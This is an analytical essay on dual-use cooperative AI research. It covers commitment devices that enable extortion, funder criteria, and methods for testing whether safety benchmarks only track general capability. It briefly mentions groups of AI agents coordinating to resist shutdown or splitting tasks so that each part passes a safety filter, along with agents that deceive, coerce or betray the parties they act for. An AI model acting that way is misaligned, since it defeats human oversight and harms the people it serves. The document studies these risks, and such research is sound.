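| Buyer will pay $70,000 on delivery | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Buyer will publish the design unless it gets the part for $10,000 | −$30,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Buyer makes the same threat while supplier vows never to sell below $70,000 | −$50,000 | −$5,000 | −$55,000 |

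The fair deal and the extortionate one have the same total, so a researcher who measured only joint gains would give the device a perfect score for both. A useful measure must also record whether anyone ends up worse off than with no deal.

Understanding is dual-use here for the same reason. To make a fair offer, the buyer has to know that the part costs $40,000 to make, and to extort the supplier, it has to know how much the supplier would lose if the design leaked. An agent that is good at working out one figure will probably be good at working out the other.

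The table's last row tests the cancellation argument. Suppose the supplier also gets the device and announces first that it will never sell for less than $70,000. The buyer sees this and has no reason to threaten, since a threat would cost it $5,000 and gain nothing. It pays $70,000, and the two gains in commitment power cancel, as Dafoe and colleagues expect. But if both announce their rules at the same moment, neither can back down, and the buyer publishes the design. Cancellation therefore depends on who commits first and whether the other side sees that commitment in time.

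If such clashes happen in a share *p* of dealings and the parties otherwise reach the fair deal, the average total is 60 − 115*p* thousand dollars, which is positive when *p* is below about 52%. The supplier's average is 30 − 80*p* thousand dollars, which is negative when *p* is above 37.5%. Between those two figures, the device raises total welfare but leaves the supplier worse off on average than if nobody had invented it.

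Dafoe and colleagues ask whether multilateral commitment mechanisms, such as legal contracts, favour cooperation more than ones that a single party can use alone. In this game they do. If the third party accepts only rules that both sides have signed, the supplier will sign the promise to pay $70,000 and refuse to sign the threat. But requiring every signatory's consent protects only the signatories. The two colluding sellers would willingly sign an agreement to keep their price at $10, and their customers would have no say in it.

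Their other candidates include trusted mediators, hardware that can verify what an agent has observed, and cheap talk, meaning nonbinding messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. They consider cheap talk safer because an agent can ignore a channel that does not benefit it. This protects the agent only if it notices that it is losing out, which a skilled liar would try to prevent.

They also warn that coercion can't always be removed from cooperation. People often keep cooperating because somebody will punish them if they stop, and a contract works partly because the parties accept a penalty for breaking it. The deposit in the game is a penalty of this kind.

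### The foundation's criterion

The Cooperative AI Foundation, whose trustees now include Dafoe and Clifton, adopted the cautious view. It calls the aim differential progress on cooperative intelligence, the term Clifton and Martin also used. Its criterion weighs progress on skills that raise welfare in a wide range of environments against progress on dual-use skills, such as those useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others.

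The result of applying this criterion depends mostly on which environments the assessor includes in "a wide range of environments" and how much weight each one gets. An assessor who tested the commitment device only where a supplier must invest first would see only benefits. Adding a counterpart who holds a secret would reveal its use for extortion, and adding competing sellers would reveal its use for collusion. The foundation does not list the environments, and it says that defining cooperative intelligence itself still requires further research.

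This differs from avoiding gains in general capabilities. Consider three hypothetical projects with made-up results:

| Project | General capabilities | Dual-use skills |
|---|---|---|
| A registry of agreements that every party has signed | No change | Small gain |
| Training agents to work out what a counterpart most fears losing | No change | Large gain |
| A memory method that helps agents keep long-term agreements | Large gain | Small gain |

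Tests on standard benchmarks would raise concerns only about the memory method. The foundation's criterion would count mainly against training agents to find a counterpart's fears, which might not change a model's score in mathematics or general knowledge. In the previous section's formula, ΔS − λΔC, the foundation is mostly concerned with what goes into the safety gain ΔS, while Hendrycks and Mazeika's warning about externalities concerns the capability gain ΔC.

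One could read the criterion more broadly. The foundation gives the alignment problem as an example of its concern, because a gap between an AI system's goals and people's goals becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more generally intelligent. Better general reasoning also helps an agent deceive, so an assessor could count it as a dual-use skill, and the memory method would then fail too. But on this reading nearly every project that improves an AI agent would have some dual-use effect, and the assessor would need to measure its size.

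Measurement is the weak point in both approaches. Clifton and Martin said that researchers must be able to define and measure differential progress rigorously to know whether the field is making it, and they described their own work on this as early-stage. A year later, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) wrote in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* that it was important to make sure that measurements favour beneficial uses, but still unclear how to do so. They added that other parties might easily take advantage of an AI system that always acted cooperatively. A benchmark that rewarded constant cooperation could therefore steer developers towards agents that are easy to exploit.

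In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli, writing as the foundation's associate director for research and grants, recommends that researchers study one property of an agent at a time, first finding out how it affects the outcomes of interactions and then measuring how strongly a given agent has it. Her list includes trustworthiness, the ability to make credible statements, coerciveness and deception. She doesn't claim that any of these is good or bad in itself, because whether a property is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where people deploy the agent. A single score for "cooperative skill" therefore can't show differential progress. An assessor needs at least one measure of the skill and another of how agents with that skill affect the people they deal with.

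### What the 2025 call asked for

The Cooperative AI Foundation included much of this in its 2025 call for research proposals. One of the call's two highest priorities was cooperation-relevant capabilities, where the foundation preferred metrics that separate desirable uses from undesirable ones. The foundation also invited work on whether beneficial capabilities can be developed differentially at all, and it deserves credit for treating its own central idea as something that research might refute.

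The other top priority was propensities. The Cooperative AI Foundation noted that the same propensity can help cooperation in one setting and contribute to conflict in another, and gave punitiveness as its example. An agent that punishes cheats can deter cheating in a market, but two agents that each see the other as the cheat may keep punishing each other indefinitely. A funder therefore can't avoid the dual-use problem by funding only research on propensities.

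The general guidance, *Research Grants 2025*, added two rules that affect externalities indirectly. First, the foundation was much less likely to give a high impact score to work in settings where all agents share one goal, because it believes the most important cooperation failures occur between agents with different objectives. Agents that share a goal have little reason to lie to each other, so training them together should teach less deception. But companies already have good reasons to build teams of agents that work well for a single customer, so much of that work will happen anyway. Mixed-motive research is riskier, but it also lets researchers see how agents use their skills.

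Under the second rule, the foundation was unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, since such research can usually attract other funding. The stated purpose was to avoid paying for work that others would do soon anyway. The rule also screens out some capability research, because the abilities that companies pay most for are often general ones. But it would not stop a grant to a team with no commercial aims, even though such a team can discover a training method that companies then use widely.

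Applicants were not asked to estimate their project's effect on general capabilities, either on the page about cooperation-relevant capabilities or in the general guidance. An applicant could meet every preference about dual-use skills without addressing that effect.

One grant from this period, listed by the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), funds *AI Coercive Capabilities*, a project by Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University in Sweden. She received 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025 and 2026, the first grant in the foundation's track for early-career researchers. The project aims to develop practical ways to measure the capabilities that underlie coercion and to model the risks at different capability levels. The foundation's reasoning is similar to that of the bargaining game. It argues that strong coercive capabilities could cause large-scale harm through misuse,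 but that some of them, such as making commitments more credible, are also essential for cooperation.

This is a good choice for a funder who doubts the cancellation argument. The project measures coercive skill and, as described, doesn't train agents to have more of it, so it should add little to general capabilities. It could also supply the figures the argument lacks, such as how much more coercive skill strong models have than weak ones. The remaining danger is that somebody uses the tests as a training target. Chan, Riché and Clifton acknowledged in general terms that interventions to improve AI systems may be dual-use. In this case, one developer could use a test to find and remove a tendency to make threats, while another could use it to train for that tendency.

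The foundation also funds work other than measurement. A team at New York University received $150,974 to help agents adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners. The researchers plan to test whether the agents can form stable, mutually beneficial coalitions and resist exploitation in Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of a strategy board game. Adapting quickly to strangers can also help an agent exploit them, so whether this counts as differential progress will depend on whether resistance to exploitation improves as much as the ability to adapt.

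Research on these questions is still under way. The Cooperative AI Foundation has scheduled a seminar for November 2026 on how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce each other.

### The multi-agent safety fund of 2026

The foundation's next large call dealt with capability gains more openly. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of large groups of interacting agents. Its partners are the foundation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call. Google's charitable arm also supports the fund.

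Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists "Capability advancement" among the topics the funders will not support. The entry covers work aimed primarily at increasing the individual or collective capabilities of AI agents, explicitly including their general cooperative capabilities, "in the absence of a clear safety motivation". The funders also exclude any project that mainly improves performance on some task and treats safety as an afterthought, "regardless of framing". The Cooperative AI Foundation repeats the entry on its own site.

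This rule goes further than the 2025 guidance because it explicitly lets a safety fund refuse to pay for cooperative capability itself. Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis would not justify it, since on their view broad gains in cooperative competence are usually good in themselves. A team that proposed only to make agents better negotiators would now have to show a safety purpose from the start.

But the funders judge a project by its aim, and a capabilities externality is a side effect. A team that sincerely sets out to reduce deception among agents passes this test even if its method also makes the agents much better planners. None of the fund's eight selection criteria covers how far a project might raise general capabilities. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviewers do consider whether a project would improve people's ability to understand, evaluate or control risks, and whether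 some market failure makes a commercial solution unlikely.

The fund is stronger on dual-use skills. It excludes methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers test the agents only alone or in pairs. For example, the two colluding sellers would look like excellent cooperators in a test of the pair alone, and only a test that included their customers would reveal the harm. The funders also want researchers to test whether groups of agents can do dangerous things that no single member can, such as coordinating to resist shutdown or splitting up a task so that each agent's part passes its safety filter.

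The commitment methods described in the call come close to the device in the bargaining game. The funders want agents to be able to make credible commitments without a third party to enforce them. They are especially interested in commitments that are conditional on each other and in ways to revoke a commitment verifiably. They also ask for defences against threats and malicious delegates, meaning agents that betray the party they act for. Mutual conditions would address the extortion in the game if they worked like the requirement that both sides sign. Revocation could prevent the disaster in the table's last row, but it would also weaken the buyer's promise to pay unless the supplier had to agree to it. A project in this area would have to solve both problems at once, and the funders leave it to applicants to explain how.

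### The National Science Foundation's exclusion

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had written a similar exclusion three years earlier. Its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, issued with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million over two years for research on safety in systems that use machine learning. NSF ruled out projects whose safety gains would come mainly as a "downstream effect" of better scores on performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

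*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a LessWrong post announcing the programme, describes research with high capabilities externalities as explicitly out of scope. NSF's rule is narrower and excludes projects that make systems safer by improving their standard performance. NSF would reject, for example, a proposal to make a warehouse robot safer by training it to recognise objects more accurately so that it bumps into fewer people. Another team might develop a monitor that stops the robot whenever it meets something unfamiliar, and in the process find a way to train all such systems in half the time. Its proposal would stay in scope despite the large capabilities externality, because the safety gain doesn't depend on the faster training.

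The NSF's exclusion matches one part of Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice, that safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would. It doesn't cover the other part, which is to avoid raising general capabilities. The projects the NSF later funded fit that reading. In one, Harvard researchers are developing ways to deploy generative AI with mathematical assurances that it will not stray from its intended behaviour. Better scores on standard tasks would not provide such assurances.

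The NSF rule would exclude a proposal whose agents reach more agreements simply because they reason better. The 2026 fund might accept that proposal if the applicants had a clear safety motivation, but it would reject a project whose main result was a stronger negotiator, even if the training improved only bargaining skill and left standard scores unchanged. The foundation's 2025 preferences would favour a project that could tell honest persuasion from manipulation, a distinction the NSF rule does not include.

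In all three cases a reviewer has to judge from the proposal's text, because none of these rules makes applicants measure general capabilities with and without their method. NSF could easily have required this. It told applicants that it would return without review any proposal that lacked one of four labelled sections, on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation. A fifth section, committing the team to report a safety metric and a few standard benchmarks before and after applying its method, would have let reviewers check for the externalities that, according to the LessWrong post, NSF had already excluded.

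## Testing whether a safety benchmark only tracks general capability

None of these funding rules requires a measurement, but a reviewer can make a useful one before the project starts. Many teams promise to raise the score on a safety or cooperation benchmark, and the reviewer can check whether more capable models already score higher on it without work aimed at raising that score.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to test whether a safety benchmark only tracks general capability, and applied it to dozens of language models. Safetywashing is their term for presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. It can happen innocently, when the field treats anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. Companies also do it to look responsible, and applicants to appeal to funders. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2022 advice on the safety-capabilities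 balance, contributed the idea for the study.

The researchers wanted a measurement because they distrusted verbal arguments about which safety problems scaling will solve. For most areas of safety research, they list plausible arguments on both sides. In machine ethics, one argument is that smarter AI systems will behave more morally by default, since more intelligent people tend to be more cooperative. The opposing argument is that a system can understand people's feelings without caring about them, so greater intelligence need not make it kinder. An applicant in cooperation research could use either argument, and a reviewer couldn't refute it by reasoning alone.

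### From a table of scores to one correlation

The method has five steps.

1. Collect the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks in a matrix *B*, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
2. Normalise each column so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. On a benchmark with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 75 becomes 1.5. Without this step, the benchmarks with the most widely spread scores would dominate the result.
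3. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It gives one weight per benchmark, and the squares of the weights add up to 1.
4. Multiply each of a model's normalised scores by the weight for that benchmark and add up the products. The sum is the model's capabilities score.
5. Reverse the scale of a safety benchmark if necessary, so that a higher score means a safer model. Then compute the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the capabilities scores and the safety scores. This is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

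Models that did well on one of the 12 benchmarks tended to do well on the others, which is necessary for a single number to represent all 12. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models, which developers had tuned to follow instructions, and 78.3% among 27 base models without that tuning.

Capabilities scores have no natural unit, but they can be roughly converted to standard deviations. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score 12/√12, or about 3.5. The strongest chat model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, roughly equivalent to being 1.4 standard deviations above average on every benchmark. The weakest, a very small Qwen model, scored −7.56, roughly equivalent to being 2.2 below.

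Ren and colleagues also compared safety scores with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where no public figure existed, they estimated compute as 6 × training tokens × parameters, where tokens are words or pieces of words and parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models and calculated the Spearman correlation between compute and each safety score. This check doesn't depend on the choice of capability benchmarks, so it can catch a result that the 12 benchmarks produced by accident. Among base models, compute and the capabilities score had a correlation of 96.5%, so the two measures ranked models almost identically.

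### An example with six models

Suppose a funder tests six models on two hypothetical cooperation benchmarks. One is a quiz about fair ways to divide a surplus. The other is a game in which a counterpart sometimes makes mistakes, and a model scores higher the less it exploits those mistakes. Rank 1 is the lowest score in each row.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
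| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fairness quiz | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Restraint game | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If no models tie, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

For the quiz, every difference is 1 or −1, so the squares add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. For the game, the differences are 3, 4, 0, 1, −4 and −4. Their squares add up to 58, so ρ = 1 − 348/210 = −0.66. The funder would suspect that more capable models learn the quiz answers anyway but exploit mistakes more.

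Six models are too few to be sure of either correlation. If quiz scores were unrelated to capability, 21 of the 720 possible rankings (about 3%) would still give a correlation of 0.83 or higher. If game scores were unrelated to capability, 63 rankings (about 9%) would give −0.66 or lower.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. If all six models kept the same ranking but scored between 90 and 91 on the quiz, ρ would still be 0.83, even though greater capability barely changed the score. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how steeply a safety score rises with capability. A company can advertise a bigger model as safer only if the correlation and the slope are both high.

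### What Ren and colleagues found

They report correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means ρ = 0.822. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
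| MT-Bench | Gives answers that match people's preferences | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
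| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the paper cites a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. ETHICS therefore tracked general capability about as closely as one of these sections tracks the other. Pairs of the paper's capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% among chat models.

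Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. They don't derive this threshold, though it is about two standard deviations below the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with general capability. These included GPQA (77.7%) and QuALITY (88.8%), which researchers use to study how people could supervise systems whose work they can't fully check.

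Two benchmarks for the same safety property could give opposite results. In BBQ, a test of social bias, some questions don't contain enough information for an answer, and a biased model relies on a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a −37.3% correlation with general capability. The correlation was 76.8% on the questions that do contain enough information, which mainly test reading comprehension. BBQ includes the second kind only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had presented scores on it as safety results.

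The calibration results depended just as much on the choice of metric. Let *p* be the share of answers a model gets right when it states a confidence of *c*. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *c*)², which measures miscalibration, plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. The two perfectly calibrated models described earlier differ in Brier score only because of the second term.

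Ren and colleagues compared the Brier score with root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the Brier score's calibration term. Among chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score and 20.1% with RMS calibration error. The gap was similar for image classifiers, at 98.5% and 15.2%.

The paper reports that the choice of dataset made no significant difference, but its appendix includes an exception. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, RMS calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with general capability, above the paper's 40% threshold. The correlation fell to −7.0% after temperature tuning, a routine correction that rescales the models' confidence. RMS calibration error is still much the better metric for comparing models, but even a well-chosen metric can exceed the threshold on one dataset.

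### Knowledge and propensity

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on benchmarks of behaviour may not. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what matters morally in a situation. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy benchmark test what a model tends to do, and more capable models did worse on both.

This resembles the distinction between cooperative capability and cooperative propensity. If the pattern carried over to cooperation, more capable models would score higher on a quiz about fair division without necessarily dividing things more fairly. The next section compares this prediction with data from cooperation benchmarks.

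The pattern rests on few benchmarks and has exceptions. IFEval tests behaviour, namely whether a model follows simple instructions such as a word limit, yet its correlation with general capability among chat models was 57.8%. On MACHIAVELLI's measure of ethical violations, the correlation was −52.9% for chat models but 8.3% for base models. Ren and colleagues warn against ever relying on such a distinction without testing it. A reviewer can use the pattern to guess which cooperation benchmarks need checking first, but shouldn't let an applicant skip the check just because the benchmark measures a "propensity".

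### How much 26 models can show

Suppose a cooperation benchmark has a correlation of exactly 0.40 across 26 models. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert ρ to a quantity *z* whose errors are roughly symmetrical:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.40, *z* is 0.424. The standard error of *z* for a rank correlation is about √(1.06/(*n* − 3)), which is √(1.06/23) = 0.215 for 26 models. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.003 to 0.844, which corresponds to correlations from about 0 to 0.69.

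A benchmark on the 40% line could therefore have nothing to do with general capability, or it could track capability as closely as capability benchmarks track each other. The same calculation gives very different amounts of confidence in the published results:

| Benchmark | Measured ρ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.92 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | −0.08 to 0.64 |
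| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.37 |

The results for ETHICS and sycophancy hold despite sampling error. Ren and colleagues count Discrim-Eval, a bias benchmark, as only weakly correlated with general capability, but its true correlation could be as high as 62.1%. That is the figure they found for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes and which they count as highly correlated. An assessor would need about 59 models to bring the upper end of the confidence interval for a correlation of 40% down to 60%.

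Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. One company built them at about the same time by similar methods, so they provide less evidence than eight unrelated models would.

### When the models change

The correlation also depends on which models an assessor tests. In the six-model example, the quiz has a correlation of 0.83, but if the funder tests only the three most capable models, their quiz ranks become 1, 3 and 2, and ρ drops to 0.5. Narrowing the range of capability usually weakens a correlation because noise can more easily reverse small differences. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, so their figures cover a much larger difference in scale than a company faces when choosing between this year's two best models.

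Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, warns that benchmarks show higher correlations when they cover models released over a long period, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show that results from a small group of models can be misleading. They tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks of agent safety. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the agent behaved unsafely. They also measured each model's specificity on R-Judge, which is the share of harmless records it correctly judges harmless. The correlation between specificity and MMLU scores was 0.85 across their first nine models, higher than for any safety benchmark in the table above, but only 0.16 across 20 models.

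Another apparent pattern disappeared in the same way. Among seven models, those with higher specificity on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

R-Judge can be scored by metrics other than specificity, and the choice of metric again affected the result. On the same 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, and 0.76 for F1, the benchmark's headline score. F1 also has a more serious problem, because a model that labels every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

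Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same company. On two safety tests, avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios and resisting jailbreaks, the correlation between safety and capability was positive in some companies and negative in others, and averaged near zero. After adjusting for capability, they found large safety differences between companies. The test scenarios were artificial and each company contributed few models, but the result raises doubts about correlations measured across the whole industry. Companies that train more capable models may also spend more on safety training, in which case benchmark scores would rise with capability even if scale alone did not improve them.

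The broadest recent check partly supports Ren and colleagues. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that were not saturated or sensitive to formatting. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were closer to their rankings on capability tests than to their rankings on other safety tests with the same purpose. For example, accuracy on BBQ tracked performance on reasoning benchmarks more closely than performance on other bias benchmarks. The findings held in separate analyses of models released before and after October 2024.

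But they also found that high correlations can come from a shared scoring format, which has little to do with either safety or capability. Format was a better predictor than stated subject of which benchmarks would agree. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers formed their own group, and a multiple-choice test of refusing harmful requests was closer to other multiple-choice tests than to free-form tests of refusal.

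This matters for cooperation research because the same property can be tested in very different formats. A multiple-choice quiz about what a negotiator should do shares its format with MMLU, which may explain some of the correlation between them. To find out how much, a team could give the same models the same dilemmas as multiple-choice questions and as live negotiations. Desai and colleagues can't answer this because they left out benchmarks that need more than one exchange.

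### What a negative correlation means

A safety property that correlates strongly and negatively with capability is not independent of it. On WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help build weapons, scores fell with capability even more reliably than ETHICS scores rose. Ren and colleagues reverse the scale so that less knowledge counts as safer, so the falling scores mean that more capable models know more that would help an attacker. They correctly conclude that such benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing, since a company can't make its model look safer on WMDP by making it bigger. But the negative correlation also means that the problem gets worse with every new generation of models unless somebody works on it.

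It makes more sense to distinguish three cases than to ask only whether a benchmark's correlation with general capability is under 40%, which would group WMDP (−87.5%) with Discrim-Eval (33.2%). If the correlation is strongly positive, researchers who propose to improve the property need to explain what their project adds to ordinary progress. If it is near zero, progress will probably not solve the problem but won't make it worse either. If it is strongly negative, the need for safety work increases with time, and a funder should count that in the project's favour.

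Sometimes, though, a negative correlation appears only because weak models are incapable of harm. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce dangerous outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. AgentHarm has a version of this problem because, as Wang and colleagues point out, its score counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

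In the restraint game, a weak model might not exploit a counterpart's mistake because it never noticed it. A team could check by asking each model afterwards whether the counterpart had made a mistake. If the weak models mostly answer no, their high scores reflect ignorance, and the decline among stronger models shows a previously hidden tendency to exploit mistakes. The stronger models would still be a growing danger, but the team couldn't use the weak ones as examples of good behaviour.

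Correlations with capability can also change sign between versions of the same models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation was 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. For resistance to human-written jailbreaks, it was −79.2% for base models but only −31.4% for chat models, so chat training apparently weakened the link between capability and vulnerability. A negative correlation therefore reflects current training methods, and a new method may change it.

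### From the benchmark to the project

The most important limit, noted at the start, is that a correlation across models can't settle whether a particular method raises capability. Suppose one team improves a model's quiz score by training it on thousands of explained examples of fair division, and its mathematics and knowledge scores stay the same. Another team gets the same improvement by training its model to reason at greater length about everything. Only the second team has produced a capabilities externality, even though both used the same benchmark.

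Data across models can provide a baseline for judging a project. If the quiz score usually rises by 0.8 points for each point of general capability, then a method that raises capability by Δ*C* and the quiz score by Δ*S* exceeds the trend by Δ*S* − 0.8Δ*C*. A team that gains 10 points on both the quiz and capability is 2 points above the trend, and one that gains 10 on the quiz alone is 10 points above. This comparison applies Hendrycks and Mazeika's demand that safety research improve safety more than it would have improved anyway. It requires the slope, which the rank correlation doesn't give, and the assessor must still decide how much harm the capability gain does.

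Ren and colleagues want safety benchmarks that control for capability in their design, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out the accuracy term. Researchers can also control for scale by testing the same model with and without a method, so one could argue that they don't need to avoid benchmarks that correlate highly with capability. Ren and colleagues agree that the Brier score may be reasonable for comparing calibration methods on one model, but they argue that the practice of controlling for capability doesn't last. Early work on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, and later papers drifted to metrics that didn't.

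For a funder, the objection is stronger than the reply, because the funder can write the comparison into the grant agreement instead of relying on the norms of a whole field. But if the team plans to publish its benchmark for general use, there is a real risk that companies will report it as a measure of safety, so the team should also publish the benchmark's correlation with general capability.

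Ren and colleagues also argue that if a benchmark really captures a safety property and its scores rise with scale, researchers should leave that property to ordinary progress and work on problems that will persist. They value techniques that make a safety property improve with scale when it didn't before, because further scaling then improves it without more research. By that standard, a training method that made bigger models more willing to cooperate would be a success, and it would raise the cooperation benchmark's correlation with general capability.

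This conclusion is reliable only if the benchmark is. A model's score on a test of ordinary bargaining may rise from 60% to 95% while the model still betrays its partner in the rare cases where a lot of money is at stake. Ren and colleagues answer that if such failures persist, the current benchmarks fail to capture them. That is a reason to build better tests, but a funder who has only the existing score shouldn't take its steady rise as proof that scale will solve the problem.

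### A capability scale for current models

The 12 benchmarks behind the capabilities score are outdated. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o already scored 100% on one of them and over 90% on three more. According to Epoch AI, the best models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's scale within one to three years.

Saturation matters because scores are normalised. Suppose 30 strong models each miss between two and five questions on a 200-question test. Their scores differ mostly by luck, but normalisation makes these differences as large as those on a test that separates the models well. The first principal component gives less weight to a benchmark that correlates weakly with the others, so the capabilities score won't necessarily be wrong, but it will depend on fewer benchmarks and rank the strongest models less reliably.

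The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a newer scale, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Ren and colleagues' matrix requires a score for every model on every benchmark. The ECI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models scored on several of them, so it can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they have no benchmark in common.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. Take a made-up benchmark with the curve

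expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2(ECI − 140)))

A model with an ECI of 130 would be expected to score 12%, one at 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 88% and one at 160 would score 98%. The benchmark separates the first two models by 38 points but the last two by only 10. Above 160 it barely distinguishes between models, so the ECI of stronger models has to be based on their results on harder tests.

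Epoch AI set the ECI scale arbitrarily, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and 150 to GPT-5. This doesn't affect the capabilities correlation, because the Spearman formula uses only ranks. A reviewer testing a new cooperation benchmark can therefore take the models' published ECI values, run the benchmark on the same models and go straight to calculating the correlation.

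Epoch AI acknowledges that the index has limits. Developers can train for the benchmarks it includes, so it may overstate some models' capabilities, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, which can shift the values of older models, so two models with close values might swap ranks. A model that excels only in a narrow field may get a low value. The index covers only models with at least four benchmark results, which excludes most models that a research team has fine-tuned itself, so the team would have to run the standard benchmarks on its own model.

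The check against training compute has become harder to repeat. Researchers have much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, as a reply to Epoch AI's launch post for the index pointed out. The estimate of 6 × tokens × parameters also covers only pretraining, so it misses the compute used for reinforcement learning, the method the teams described earlier used to train their negotiators.

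Newer data still support one dominant factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyzed frontier models and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, while no other component was larger than those in random data. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Ren and colleagues' average of 67.5% is therefore still a reasonable point of comparison. A cooperation benchmark with a correlation near 0.7 is as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability benchmark is to one from another category.

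Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a possible second factor, smaller than the first and on the border of statistical significance, that could matter for research on agents. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps, but weak on vision and mathematics. Negotiation is an agentic task, so a negotiation benchmark might show almost no correlation with the main capability scale but a strong one with the skills that companies are developing for their agents.

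An assessor who used only the main scale would mistake such a benchmark for a measure of something commercial development neglects. To avoid this, the assessor can also calculate the benchmark's correlation with average rank on a few agentic benchmarks unrelated to cooperation, and treat a high value as the same kind of warning.

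## How cooperation scores move with general capability

If cooperation follows the pattern found for ethics benchmarks, stronger models will get better at finding deals that benefit both sides without becoming more willing to make them. Researchers have tested dozens of language models on cooperation games but have rarely compared the results with a general capability score, so there is less evidence than for safety benchmarks.

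### Managing a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for 12 months. In one version the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below five tons, the fish population collapses.

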